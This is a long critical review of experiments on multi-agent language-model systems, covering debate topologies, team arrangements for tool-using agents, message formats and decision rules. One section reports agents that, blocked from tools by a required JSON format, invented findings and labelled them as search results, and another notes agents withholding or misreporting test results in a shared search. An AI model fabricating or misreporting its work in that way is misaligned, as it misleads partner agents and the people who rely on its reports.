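Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, ran the usual debate procedure with six agents and varied how many others each agent could read. They describe each topology by its density, the share of possible links between agents that it uses:

D = 2E / (n(n − 1)),

where E is the number of links and n the number of agents. If all six agents read one another, there are 15 links and the density is 1. In a ring, each agent reads only its two neighbours, which makes six links and a density of 2/5. Every topology started from the same first answers, so a lucky start could not favour one over another.

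The table shows the percentage of 100 questions answered correctly. MathVista consists of mathematical questions about images.

| Task and model | All read all | Density 4/5 | Density 3/5 | Ring | Input tokens saved by ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, GPT-3.5 | 64.0 ± 1.4 | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 63.0 ± 1.8 | 66.0 ± 2.3 | 41.5% |
| School mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 86.5 ± 1.5 | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 43.6% |
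| MathVista, GPT-4o | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 57.4 ± 0.6 | 57.4 ± 3.5 | 59.0 ± 1.0 | 37.6% |

On MathVista, the ring scored 59.0 percent and full connection 57.8 percent, but the error ranges overlap and the gap is about one question in 100. Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with density. A density of 3/5 gave the best score on school mathematics and the worst on algebra. The results therefore support only the claim that agents can read the work of two peers instead of five at much lower cost and with no visible loss of accuracy.

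Results with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, were similar. The agents judged which of two chatbot responses was more helpful in 500 examples, and which was less harmful in another 500. Agents connected in a ring agreed with human judges about one percentage point more often than fully connected agents did, and used less than half as many input tokens.

To find out why sparse debate remains accurate, Li and colleagues showed an agent different numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to three mathematics questions, 100 times for each combination. Seeing more solutions made the agent more accurate when most were correct and less accurate when most were wrong. A dense network can therefore speed up correction on easy questions and spread errors on hard ones. Agents in sparse networks also took more rounds to agree, as Bertalanič and Fortuna's model of conformity would predict. Three questions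 are too few to show how often each effect occurs.

### Random partners against elaborate routing

Since 2024, researchers have built programs that learn which agents should read each other's work, or that change who reads whom during a debate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, compared such methods with choosing partners at random. Eight copies of one model debated for up to 14 rounds, and each agent read the work of two others per round. In the random version, a program picked those two at random each round.

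One of the more elaborate methods chose the topology from a measure of the team's uncertainty:

U = H / (2 log n) + c / (2n).

Here n is the number of agents, c is the number that changed their answer since the last round, and H is the entropy of the current answers, which is 0 when all agree and log n when all differ. Suppose five of eight agents answer A, three answer B, and two have just changed their minds. The entropy is 0.66, so U = 0.66/4.16 + 2/16, or about 0.28. The program uses a ring when U is below one third. It gives each agent one fixed neighbour and one random partner when U is between one third and two thirds, and two random partners when U is above two thirds. The formula measures disagreement, not error, so a team that is unanimously wrong scores 0 once its answers settle.

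The table gives average results for GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge.

| How agents get partners | Accuracy, % | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 76.3 | 57,250 |
| One neighbour, one random partner | 77.1 | 57,520 |
| Two random partners | 76.9 | 57,380 |
| Chosen by the uncertainty measure | 76.5 | 57,320 |
| Learned from practice questions | 76.3 | 57,590 |
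| Two random partners, stopping after round 3 | 77.3 | 12,360 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, debates with random partners scored 43.3 percent when set to stop after round 3, and 48.7 percent when Wang and colleagues cut longer debates off at that round. That gap of about five points is wider than the spread among all the full-length methods on this benchmark, which scored from 39.3 to 42.0 percent. Most of the reported averages and standard deviations match what three runs of 50 questions would produce, although the paper reports five runs. If there were only 50 questions, each would be worth two points in a single run.

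Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Across 12 combinations of model and task, they detected no advantage for the ring or the uncertainty measure over random partners, and no consistent advantage for random partners either.

Stopping early had a much larger effect on token use. GPT-5.6 Luna used less than a quarter of the tokens when it stopped after round 3, and its accuracy was higher on all three tasks. But GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 96.0 to 91.3 percent on school mathematics, so designers should test the cutoff on the model and task they plan to use. Every team in this study was sparsely connected, so the results add no evidence about fully connected teams.

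### Five ways to organise agents that use tools

Debaters answer a question in text. Agents that search the web or edit files also have to take actions, and each action can change what the next agent finds. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising such agents:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs together.
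- In a decentralized team, all agents read one another's work over several rounds and reach a consensus.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator, an agent that assigns and checks work, communicates with each of the others, but they don't communicate with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets some of the other agents communicate directly.

The independent team's final step combines the outputs without comparing them. This is not voting, so a poor result for this team is not evidence against voting without discussion.

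The revised version of the paper covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model ran in all five arrangements on six benchmarks, except that Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. This leaves 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team.

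| Benchmark | One agent, % | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

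These are relative changes, so the 80.8 percent gain on financial research is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent of tasks, and the 70 percent loss on PlanCraft is a fall from 56.8 to 17.0 percent. The average change over all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent. Decentralized teams did best on web research (+9.2 percent) and office tasks (+5.6 percent).

The kind of task mattered more than the topology. All four kinds of team gained at least 57 percent on financial research and lost at least 39 percent on PlanCraft, which is set in Minecraft. A question about a merger divides easily, because one agent can search the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the blocks and craft the wall, in that order. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another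 to the inventory, but only the third agent did necessary work, because the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues report that they matched the computation of single agents and teams, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other details in the paper make that doubtful. The settings allow a single agent 10 steps, a decentralized team of three up to 27, and the three workers in a centralized team up to 45. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralized teams 27.7. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralized teams, with nearly the same success rate, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. Some of the teams' gain on financial research may therefore come from extra searching. It is harder to attribute their loss on PlanCraft to unequal computation,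 because they did worse despite having more steps in total.

### The 45 percent level

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results, using the capability of the language model, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of communication. In the fitted equation, the terms that involve the number of agents n and the single agent's success rate P include

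(0.040 − 0.236 P) × log(1 + n),

with both P and the logarithm rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On these terms alone, adding agents helps when P is below 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, and hurts when it is above. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45 percent. If one agent already solves more than that, they conclude, a team tends to do worse.

The averages for each benchmark fit the rule loosely. Teams gained most on financial research, where a single agent succeeded 35 percent of the time, and lost most on PlanCraft, where it succeeded 57 percent of the time. But decentralized teams gained slightly on office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was well above the supposed limit, and centralized teams lost on command-line tasks, where it was well below. In a further check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule held for 15 of 16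 combinations of model and benchmark. Each success rate in that check came from only 20 tasks and typically had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The 45 percent figure is better treated as a rough guide than as a threshold, for three reasons. First, the coefficient of 0.040 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be far from 45 percent. Second, the coefficient of −0.236 appeared significant (p = 0.004) until Kim and colleagues accounted for similarity among results on the same benchmark, which raised p to 0.105. Third, although they still call this saturation their most robust finding, the term that stayed significant is the single agent's success rate by itself. That term shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are easier in general, not that adding agents hurts.

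Random variation could also produce part of the pattern. A single agent that does well on 50 questions by chance gets a high P, and a team tested on the same questions will probably not be as lucky. Adding agents then seems to hurt wherever the single agent scored high, even if the team is just as capable.

The statistical model fits only modestly, explaining about 37 percent of the variation in results held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of communication add very little. The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 percent of held-out cases. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on web research, it predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, and a centralized or decentralized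 team did better each time. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored 39 percent and a single agent scored 45 percent.

### What the error amplification figures measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. They estimated these figures from the tokens in records of each run. The figures measure how much extra work coordination failures cause, not the ratio of wrong answers.

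A task-level ratio divides the team's share of failed tasks by the single agent's share. The single agents failed 53.4 percent of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. Kim and colleagues give the task-level ratio as roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below shows the ratio calculated from their average success rates, which is somewhat lower for three of the four kinds of team.

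| Arrangement | Tasks solved, % | Trace-level amplification | Ratio of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent team | 37.0 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized team | 47.7 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized team | 46.3 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

On average, an independent team therefore failed about 18 percent more tasks than a single agent, not 17 times as many. Decentralized teams had more trace-level amplification than centralized teams but failed slightly fewer tasks. In the statistical model, amplification by itself had no detectable effect on success once the other measures were included.

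It is also unclear what the figure of 17.2 represents. Independent teams have the highest estimate of work caused by coordination failures, even though their agents never communicate and Kim and colleagues record no such failures for them. The success rates in the table appear to average only the four benchmarks in the study's first version, although Kim and colleagues attribute them to all six.

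The orchestrator's effect is clearer in counts of specific errors. Single agents lost track of an established fact or requirement in 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for centralized teams and 11.2 percent for decentralized ones. Extra channels also led to misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures, which affected 1.8 percent of cases in centralized teams, 3.2 percent in decentralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams.

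### Where to put the stronger model

In 2024 debate experiments by Li and colleagues, a team of models of different strength did slightly better with the strongest at the centre. The team had one GPT-3.5 agent and five weaker Mistral agents. It judged the harmlessness of responses correctly 67.0 percent of the time when all the others could read the GPT-3.5 agent's output, and 65.8 percent when only one could. In the second case, a weaker agent at the centre had to pass on the GPT-3.5 agent's reasoning, which took an extra round and lost some of it.

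Kim and colleagues found the opposite for orchestrators on web research. With models from each of three companies, a weak orchestrator directing strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator directing weak workers, by 2 to 5 percentage points on 100 tasks. These gaps are small, and the two studies need not conflict. Everyone in a debate sees the central agent's solution, so a strong agent there can help the whole team. An orchestrator mostly assigns and combines work, so using the strong model as orchestrator leaves the searching to weaker ones.

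### Reading other proposals before or after writing one

Agents that read one another's solutions early may drop a promising approach of their own. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested this on 11 tasks, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. A program scored each solution. They used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in mixed-model and single-model teams, all with the same limits on tokens and time.

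The score runs from 0 for a trivial solution to 1 for the best known result. The table shows each team's average gain over the same agents working independently, on eight tasks with five runs of each.

| How the agents interact | Same model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Each revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solves, one reviews, one revises | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Two debate, and a third merges their solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 |
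| All propose independently, and another agent merges the proposals | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Mixed teams lost on average in the three arrangements where agents worked from one another's solutions, and gained slightly when agents proposed solutions independently. Ann and colleagues call this loss the interaction tax, and conclude that reading complete solutions erases the variety that makes mixed teams useful.

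The averages depend heavily on individual tasks. Mixed debate lost 0.60 on circle packing, and its average over the other seven tasks is close to zero. Debate among copies of one model lost 0.52 on circle packing, so mixing models was not the main problem there. The difference between same-model and mixed debate comes mostly from one combinatorics task, where copies of one model gained 0.31 and mixed teams lost 0.14.

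The evidence that mixing models helps depends on one task, a problem named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a separate experiment with 120 runs on three tasks, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than teams of one model, but without the Erdős problem the advantage fell to 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. On that problem, GPT-4o always proposed the same constant function, which scored 0.71, while Claude and Gemini averaged less than 0.15. The mixed team gained by including GPT-4o, not by combining different ideas.

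Results on the combinatorics task, where lower raw scores are better, give some direct evidence about timing. Debaters using different models improved from 889 to 72 after exchanging criticisms, then worsened to 274 in the round when they read full solutions. Copies of one model improved throughout, from 436 to 132 to 66. But the program was supposed to submit the best-scoring solution from the whole run, so a bad last round should not by itself have worsened the final result.

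Ann and colleagues also report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after it. The first figure is for independent proposals alone, and the second is for independent proposals with a final merging step. Debate scored 0.312, almost the same as independent proposals alone, so this measure does not show that debaters converged.

Proposing independently works well here partly because a program can score every proposal and identify the best one. A team answering an open question usually has no such program and has to choose by voting or using a judge. Even with a scoring program, no team beat the best single-agent method on average. This comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of three single-agent methods did best on each task.

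### When criticism helps

In two of the tasks, a solution counts only if it obeys a rule. In the knapsack problem, an agent picks valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A critic can easily diagnose and repair an overweight selection by adding up the weights and removing an item. In the other task, the agent picks as many numbers as it can from 1 to 100 so that no three are evenly spaced. A set that contains 14, 37 and 60 breaks the rule, but a critic may have to check many combinations to find those three.

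In ten runs of each kind, debate among different models produced a valid knapsack solution every time, while debate among copies of one model did so twice. On the spacing task, debate among different models never produced a valid set, while debate among copies of one model did so six times. Ann and colleagues conclude that criticism helps when a fault is easy to locate but can do harm otherwise. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but each comes from a single task.

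Both comparisons are between mixed-model and same-model debate, so they don't show whether criticism itself helps. Ann and colleagues tested that separately, using only Gemini and 15 runs per condition, and found that criticism helped on both tasks. Valid solutions rose from none to 47 percent on the knapsack problem, and from none to 73 percent on the spacing task, where faults are supposedly hard to find. The difficulty of finding faults therefore can't explain the results alone. How well a particular critic and solver work together may matter as much.

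Criticism worked less well on tasks without a clear rule to break. The first round of criticism made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs on two tasks that reward gradual improvement, but in none of the runs on the two tasks with strict rules.

### Free and automatic reporting in a shared search

Agents that search for a solution together can save effort by telling one another what has failed. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much communication such a search needs, then tested whether language-model agents communicate that much.

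How much agents learn from a failed attempt depends on the task. A wrong guess at a password rules out only that guess, but when agents look for a faulty combination of software settings, learning that one setting is not involved rules out every combination that contains it. Agents also create new wrong combinations by adding settings to existing ones, so the number of wrong combinations keeps growing unless agents eliminate them quickly enough.

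In the model, the number of wrong candidates changes in each round by a factor of roughly

r = b(1 − mq)^d,

where b is the number of new candidates that each one produces, m is the number of tests per agent, q is the chance that one reported result eliminates a given candidate, and d is the number of agents each agent hears from. Suppose there are 16 possible settings, each candidate contains two of them and produces two new ones, and each agent runs one test per round. A report that rules out one setting eliminates a given candidate with probability 2/16. An agent that hears from nobody sees its wrong candidates double. With eight reports, the factor is 2 × (7/8)⁸, or about 0.69, and the wrong candidates die out.

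For searches of this kind, the number of contacts at which growth turns into decline is approximately

d_c ≈ 2L ln b / (mT),

where L is the number of possible settings and T the number of settings in the full solution. With 16 possible settings and a solution of four, each agent needs to hear from five or six others. The requirement falls as the solution gets longer, because a candidate with more settings has more ways to fail. It rises when agents search down separate branches, as in tracing a fault from a system to a component to a line of code, because a result from one branch eliminates nothing in the others.

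Zheng and colleagues first tested this with 40 rule-based programs on an artificial puzzle, a configuration problem from aircraft collision-avoidance software, and a search for the terms of a physical equation. The measured thresholds were close to the predictions on the first two tasks and about 17 percent higher on the third.

They then replaced the programs with agents based on Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-6 Luna, and compared three conditions. In the first, a program automatically sent the true result of every test to a fixed number of other agents. In the second, the agents had the same shared goal but decided for themselves whom to tell and what to report, and could misreport results. In the third, they had the same freedom but each pursued its own success.

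The language-model agents only partly fitted the theory. Some did not tell their neighbours what they had found. Agents also copied one another's choices, which wastes tests, and adopted strategies that helped them individually but reduced the benefit of working together. The theory assumes that agents choose their tests independently and at random, so it would not apply even if their results were reported automatically.

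The free conditions relax several constraints at once, letting agents choose the recipients, the content and whether to be truthful. A designer who only wants to keep agents from staying silent could automate reporting and still let them choose which tests to run. This is easy here because each result is a yes or no that a program can copy. If agents have to share a partial diagnosis or a plan, the designer also has to decide what form the report should take.

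## Experiments on the form of messages

Experiments on form change how the agents write to each other while keeping the team and the task the same. A yes-or-no test result fits into almost any form, but a request or a partial finding may lose information when an agent has to fit it into fixed fields.

### One message in three forms

Suppose Bob holds an encrypted line that only Carol can decode, and Alice sits between them. The table shows Bob's request to Alice in three forms. The free-text and typed versions are adapted from an example in *CypherMAS*, and the labelled version uses slots like those in *MAS-PromptBench*.

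| Form | Bob's message to Alice |
|---|---|
| Free text | Hi Alice, my line is "T6 91 wooS" and Carol has the decoder. Please pass it to her and let me know what she finds. |
| Labelled slots | STATUS: waiting. EVIDENCE: the line is "T6 91 wooS"; Carol has the decoder. NEXT STEP: pass the line to Carol and return the result to Bob. |
| Typed call | type = forward; ciphertext = "T6 91 wooS"; owner = Bob; target = Carol |

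In free text, Bob can add anything Alice might need, such as a warning that an earlier copy may still be on its way. But if Alice passes the message on unchanged, Carol may take "my" and "me" to refer to Alice and think that the line belongs to Alice.

Labelled slots prompt Bob to state the next step while letting him word it himself. A program can check that he filled in every slot, but it can't easily check whether the contents make sense.

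In the typed call, the owner's name has its own field, which every relay must copy. A program can reject a message with a missing field and detect any change to the encrypted line. However, the call has no field for Bob's warning about the earlier copy.

### Locked boxes on a network

*CypherMAS* compares free text with typed calls on a task that requires agents only to deliver messages and use a few simple tools. Each of 25 agents has an encoded line of text and the key to another agent's line. It knows who holds the key to its own line but can write only to its neighbours, so most requests have to pass through other agents. The key holder decodes the line, other agents relay the result back, and the line's owner checks it with a tool. All 25 agents do this at once, so each also has to relay other agents' messages and decode another agent's line.

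The agents form a chain, a ring, a star with one hub, or a bipartite graph, which has two groups and links only between them. The benchmark places each key as far from its owner as possible. In the ring, that distance is 12 steps, so a request and its reply take at least 24 messages, and all 25 agents together need at least 600. The minimum total is 624 for the chain, 96 for the star and 100 for the bipartite graph.

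The researchers tested eleven open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-4B to GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. For five of these models, the table gives the share of agents that recovered their own line, first with typed messages and then with free text.

| Model | Chain | Ring | Star | Bipartite graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.48 | 0.04 → 0.33 |
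| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.55 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 0.83 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Seven models did better on average with free text. Four of them were weak models that gained almost entirely on the star and the bipartite graph, where a request needs only one relay, and they stayed at 13 percent or lower on the chain and the ring. Of the four models that did worse with free text, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b never got above 9 percent in either form. These two could not send several messages in one turn, so they handled one request and dropped the rest.

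The effect of message form varied among the stronger models. On the chain, Qwen3.8-27B's average score rose from 0.55 with typed messages to 0.96 with free text, a much larger difference than the variation between runs. On the bipartite graph, Gemma4-31B's average score fell from 1.00 with typed messages to 0.83 with free text. Two of its three free-text runs were perfect, so the average implies that only about half the agents succeeded in the third. Three runs are too few to show how often such a low score would occur.

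The researchers repeated the experiment with ten runs for four models, and the main differences were in the same direction. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, still did better with typed messages on the ring (0.62 versus 0.44). The four models did not include Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma4-31B, so the two most striking contrasts are still based on three runs each.

A team with a high average success rate can still rarely complete the whole task, so a small difference in the average can matter a great deal when a job needs every result. On the chain, no model got all 25 lines back to their owners in more than one of three runs, with either free text or typed messages. On the ring, GLM-5.2 did so in all three runs with free text but in only one with typed messages, although its average success rates were 1.00 and 0.97.

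### Repeated and lost messages

The benchmark's "LLM calls" figure counts messages sent, and an agent can send several in one turn. A low count does not necessarily mean that the agents were efficient. On the chain, Qwen3.6-27B sent 549 typed messages, fewer than the minimum of 624, because only 36 percent of its agents finished.

GLM-5.2 had the opposite problem. It repeated almost nothing in free text, but 562 of its 1,248 typed messages on the chain were duplicates. At list prices, a run cost $12.80 with typed messages and $2.45 with free text. Qwen3.6-27B sent more messages in free text, and its runs cost $2.90 with typed messages and $12.67 with free text, so neither form is reliably cheaper. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 averaged 803 typed messages, which suggests that a few very repetitive runs had inflated the earlier figure of 1,248.

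Typed messages let a program trace where each line went missing. With Qwen3.8-27B on the chain, 7 percent of the lines were lost on the way to the key holder and 36 percent on the way back. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 9 and 55 percent. An outgoing request names its destination in a separate field, but a reply names only the owner of the line, so relays must infer that the owner is also the destination. This might explain the losses on the way back, but the researchers did not test this by adding a destination field to replies. The program could not classify free-text errors in the same way, so it is unclear how Qwen3.8-27B avoided most of these losses with free text.

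The two conditions may also have differed in more than the form of messages. The published instructions for free text include a map of the network. The abridged instructions for typed messages do not show one, but they do include a type of message for asking whether a neighbour can reach someone. According to the paper, every agent could see the network. But if the agents using typed messages lacked the map, some of free text's advantage would come from the map.

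Both forms were tested only on delivery. Agents had to copy strings exactly and send them in the right direction, without judging whether a claim was true or choosing which facts mattered. This task should favour typed messages, because the designers knew in advance everything a message had to contain. Typed messages still did not consistently do better, so a fixed form doesn't guarantee reliable delivery even when its fields suit the task.

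### Accuracy before and after tuning the instructions

*MAS-PromptBench* tests message form on tasks requiring some knowledge or reasoning. Agents based on Qwen3.5-9B, with extended reasoning switched off, answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and solved LiveCodeBench programming problems. They wrote their messages as free text, labelled slots or a typed record with a fixed set of fields.

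The researchers measured accuracy before and after an automatic optimizer rewrote the agents' instructions. One optimizer, MAS-GEPA, has a larger model read records of the team's runs and revise one agent's instructions at a time. The other, MAS-MIPRO, proposes new instructions and worked examples for each agent and tests combinations of them. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over both tasks and four kinds of team.

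| Message form | Original instructions | After MAS-GEPA | After MAS-MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Labelled slots | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Typed record | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Before optimization, free text had the highest accuracy and the typed record the lowest. More structured formats gained more from optimization. MAS-GEPA added 1.6 points for free text, 2.4 for labelled slots and 4.3 for the typed record, while MAS-MIPRO added 0.1, 4.8 and 6.3. After MAS-GEPA, free text was still slightly ahead, even though it had gained the least.

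These averages include one kind of team whose agents vote without exchanging messages, so the form can affect only how each agent writes its own output. Without that kind of team, the original scores are 20.8 percent for free text, 18.8 percent for labelled slots and 18.2 percent for the typed record. The typed record scores higher than free text after optimization, with 22.2 percent against 21.3 percent for MAS-GEPA and 25.3 percent against 20.3 percent for MAS-MIPRO.

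Half of that five-point lead comes from one comparison. On HotpotQA, the scores of teams in which every agent read the others' messages rose from 28 to 48 percent with the typed record and from 29 to 33 percent with free text. Scores change in steps of one point on HotpotQA and two points on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that the tests used about 100 questions and 50 programming problems, respectively. With samples that small, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

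Some of the improvement may also have little to do with communication. HotpotQA counts an answer as correct only if its wording matches the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation, articles and spacing. One set of optimized instructions for this task tells agents to write full official names so that their answers match, which could raise a team's score even if its agents share no more facts than before.

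The results suggest that instructions matter more when the form is strict. An agent writing free text can explain a finding in its own way, while one filling in a record has to know what belongs in each field. A designer who adds fixed fields without revising the instructions may conclude prematurely that structure reduces accuracy. A comparison that tunes the instructions only for the structured version would be biased against free text.

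### When a required form blocks tool use

In *CypherMAS*, each typed message was a tool call. A designer can instead require an agent's entire reply to follow a fixed form, often in JSON, a standard notation for labelled data. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that this requirement can stop agents from using any tools.

Single agents worked on tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. The agents had tools but no required form, a required form but no tools, or both. Each model ran five times in each condition.

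All six open-weight models, from GPT-OSS-20B to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, used tools in every run when they could reply freely, but in no run when they had to reply in JSON. GPT-5.4-mini, a proprietary model, used tools in every run under both conditions, so requiring JSON does not necessarily prevent tool use.

Li and colleagues traced the problem to the software that runs the model:

1. The software converts the required form into rules about which tokens can come next.
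2. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score.
3. The software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it.
4. A Qwen model starts a tool call with a marker that begins with an angle bracket, but the required JSON record has to begin with a brace. The model therefore cannot start the call, however strongly it favours doing so.

This explains why firmer instructions did not help. Tool use stayed at zero even when the prompt demanded a search, when a setting made tool calls compulsory, and when the form had only one to three fields. Further training did not help either, because it changes the model's scores but not the rules the software applies afterwards.

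The evidence for this mechanism is strongest for Qwen models running on SGLang, the only serving program the researchers traced in detail. They also saw the loss with another program, vLLM, and took this as a sign that the model itself was partly responsible. But vLLM can block tokens in the same way, so the result does not show whether the model contributed to the loss.

Agents that could not search still filled in the form. Some left the important fields empty, some invented findings and labelled them as search results, and some wrote that a search was necessary but never made one. In a team, such an agent could send its partner a record that passed every format check even though nobody had looked anything up. The partner might notice the problem if fields were empty, but would not if the findings were invented.

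Li and colleagues tested a remedy with two passes. The agent first uses tools and gathers results with no required form. The software then calls the model again, without tools, to put those results into the form. Tool use rose from 0 to 100 percent, with five to eight tool calls per session, and every reply followed the form. The extra call uses more tokens because the model has to read the results of the first pass. The researchers counted a session as successful if the agent used a tool and returned a valid record, so they did not show that the answers were correct. For a team, the result suggests applying the form only when an agent hands over its results.

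### One-word messages in a repeated game

Message form can also affect how agents behave when their interests conflict. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two copies of the same model (Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B, Granite3.3-8B or Gemma2-9B) played ten rounds, and before each move they could send each other one sentence, one word or nothing. The researchers ran 100 games for each of six descriptions of the situation, such as a business deal or international relations.

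To measure stability, they averaged each round's cooperation rate over all the games and fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages. The instability score is the typical distance between the averages and the curve, so a perfectly smooth pattern has a score of 0.

This measure differs from reliability over repeated runs. If half the pairs always cooperated and half always defected, the average would be perfectly steady even though the games turned out very differently. A pattern can also be unstable on this measure but easy to predict. When Lore and Heydari removed randomness from the models' choices, Qwen and Granite scored 0.5236 without messages in most of the situations, which is almost exactly the score of agents that switch between cooperation and defection every round.

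In pairs, one-word messages made cooperation significantly smoother than silence in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and situation, and never made it significantly less smooth. One-sentence messages made it significantly smoother in 17. Falcon, which was already fairly stable, improved in three situations with sentences but in none with single words.

The results were more mixed in networks of 50 agents, where each agent sent one message to all its neighbours. Compared with silence, one-word messages made cooperation significantly less smooth in three of the 12 combinations of model and network, and smoother in two. Full sentences made it smoother in four and never significantly less smooth. Lore and Heydari suggest that a single word gives neighbours too little context to interpret it, and that silence may be better when agents can't send more.

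That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In seven of the 12 combinations, one-word messages had no detectable effect, and the three significant increases in instability were at most 0.024. Each combination used only ten networks. The one-word rule also limits both length and content, so the experiment cannot show whether a short message with an agreed meaning would do better. A word such as "cooperate" might work well if every agent knew that it meant the sender's next move.

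### Natural language as a constraint

Free text also limits what an agent can send. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary but writes only one token. The text leaves out the probabilities of the other tokens and most of the model's other internal calculations.

Some researchers have let agents exchange these internal values directly. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), Pham and colleagues replaced each written token in a debate with an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. They reported scores 0.5 to 5.0 percent higher than with debate in ordinary language, across five reasoning tasks and several open models. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's stored working state into a form another model could use. They reported faster responses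 and accuracy roughly 3 to 5 percent higher than when the models communicated in text.

These gains are modest, and the methods are harder to use than text. They require access to a model's internal values, which vendors of proprietary models generally do not provide. The weighted averages also work only between models that share a vocabulary, and the converter has to be trained for the models it connects.

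People can also no longer read the messages. Readable text shows which facts and requests passed between agents, so someone investigating a mistake can see that one agent never mentioned a failed test, or that another invented a search result. It is, however, an imperfect record of how an agent reached its answer, since Batra and colleagues found that debaters had often settled on an answer before writing their reasons.

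A designer who mainly wants shorter messages can still keep a readable record, because a program can turn a compact code, such as Chu and Shen's hexadecimal manual, back into readable entries. Sending internal states instead of text is easier to justify in tasks such as mathematics, where a program can often check the final answer. If agents can send payments or delete files, a few extra points of accuracy may not be worth losing a readable record of what they told each other.

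## Experiments that enforce agreement or rules

Besides requiring agents to write messages in a set form, a designer can prevent a team from answering until its agents agree, or prevent an agent from acting until it has completed a required step.

### How a discussion becomes an answer

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares seven rules for turning a discussion into an answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a longer thesis on the same experiments, adds a judge. Most teams had three copies of Llama 3 8B or 70B, each with an expert role that the model had invented for the task.

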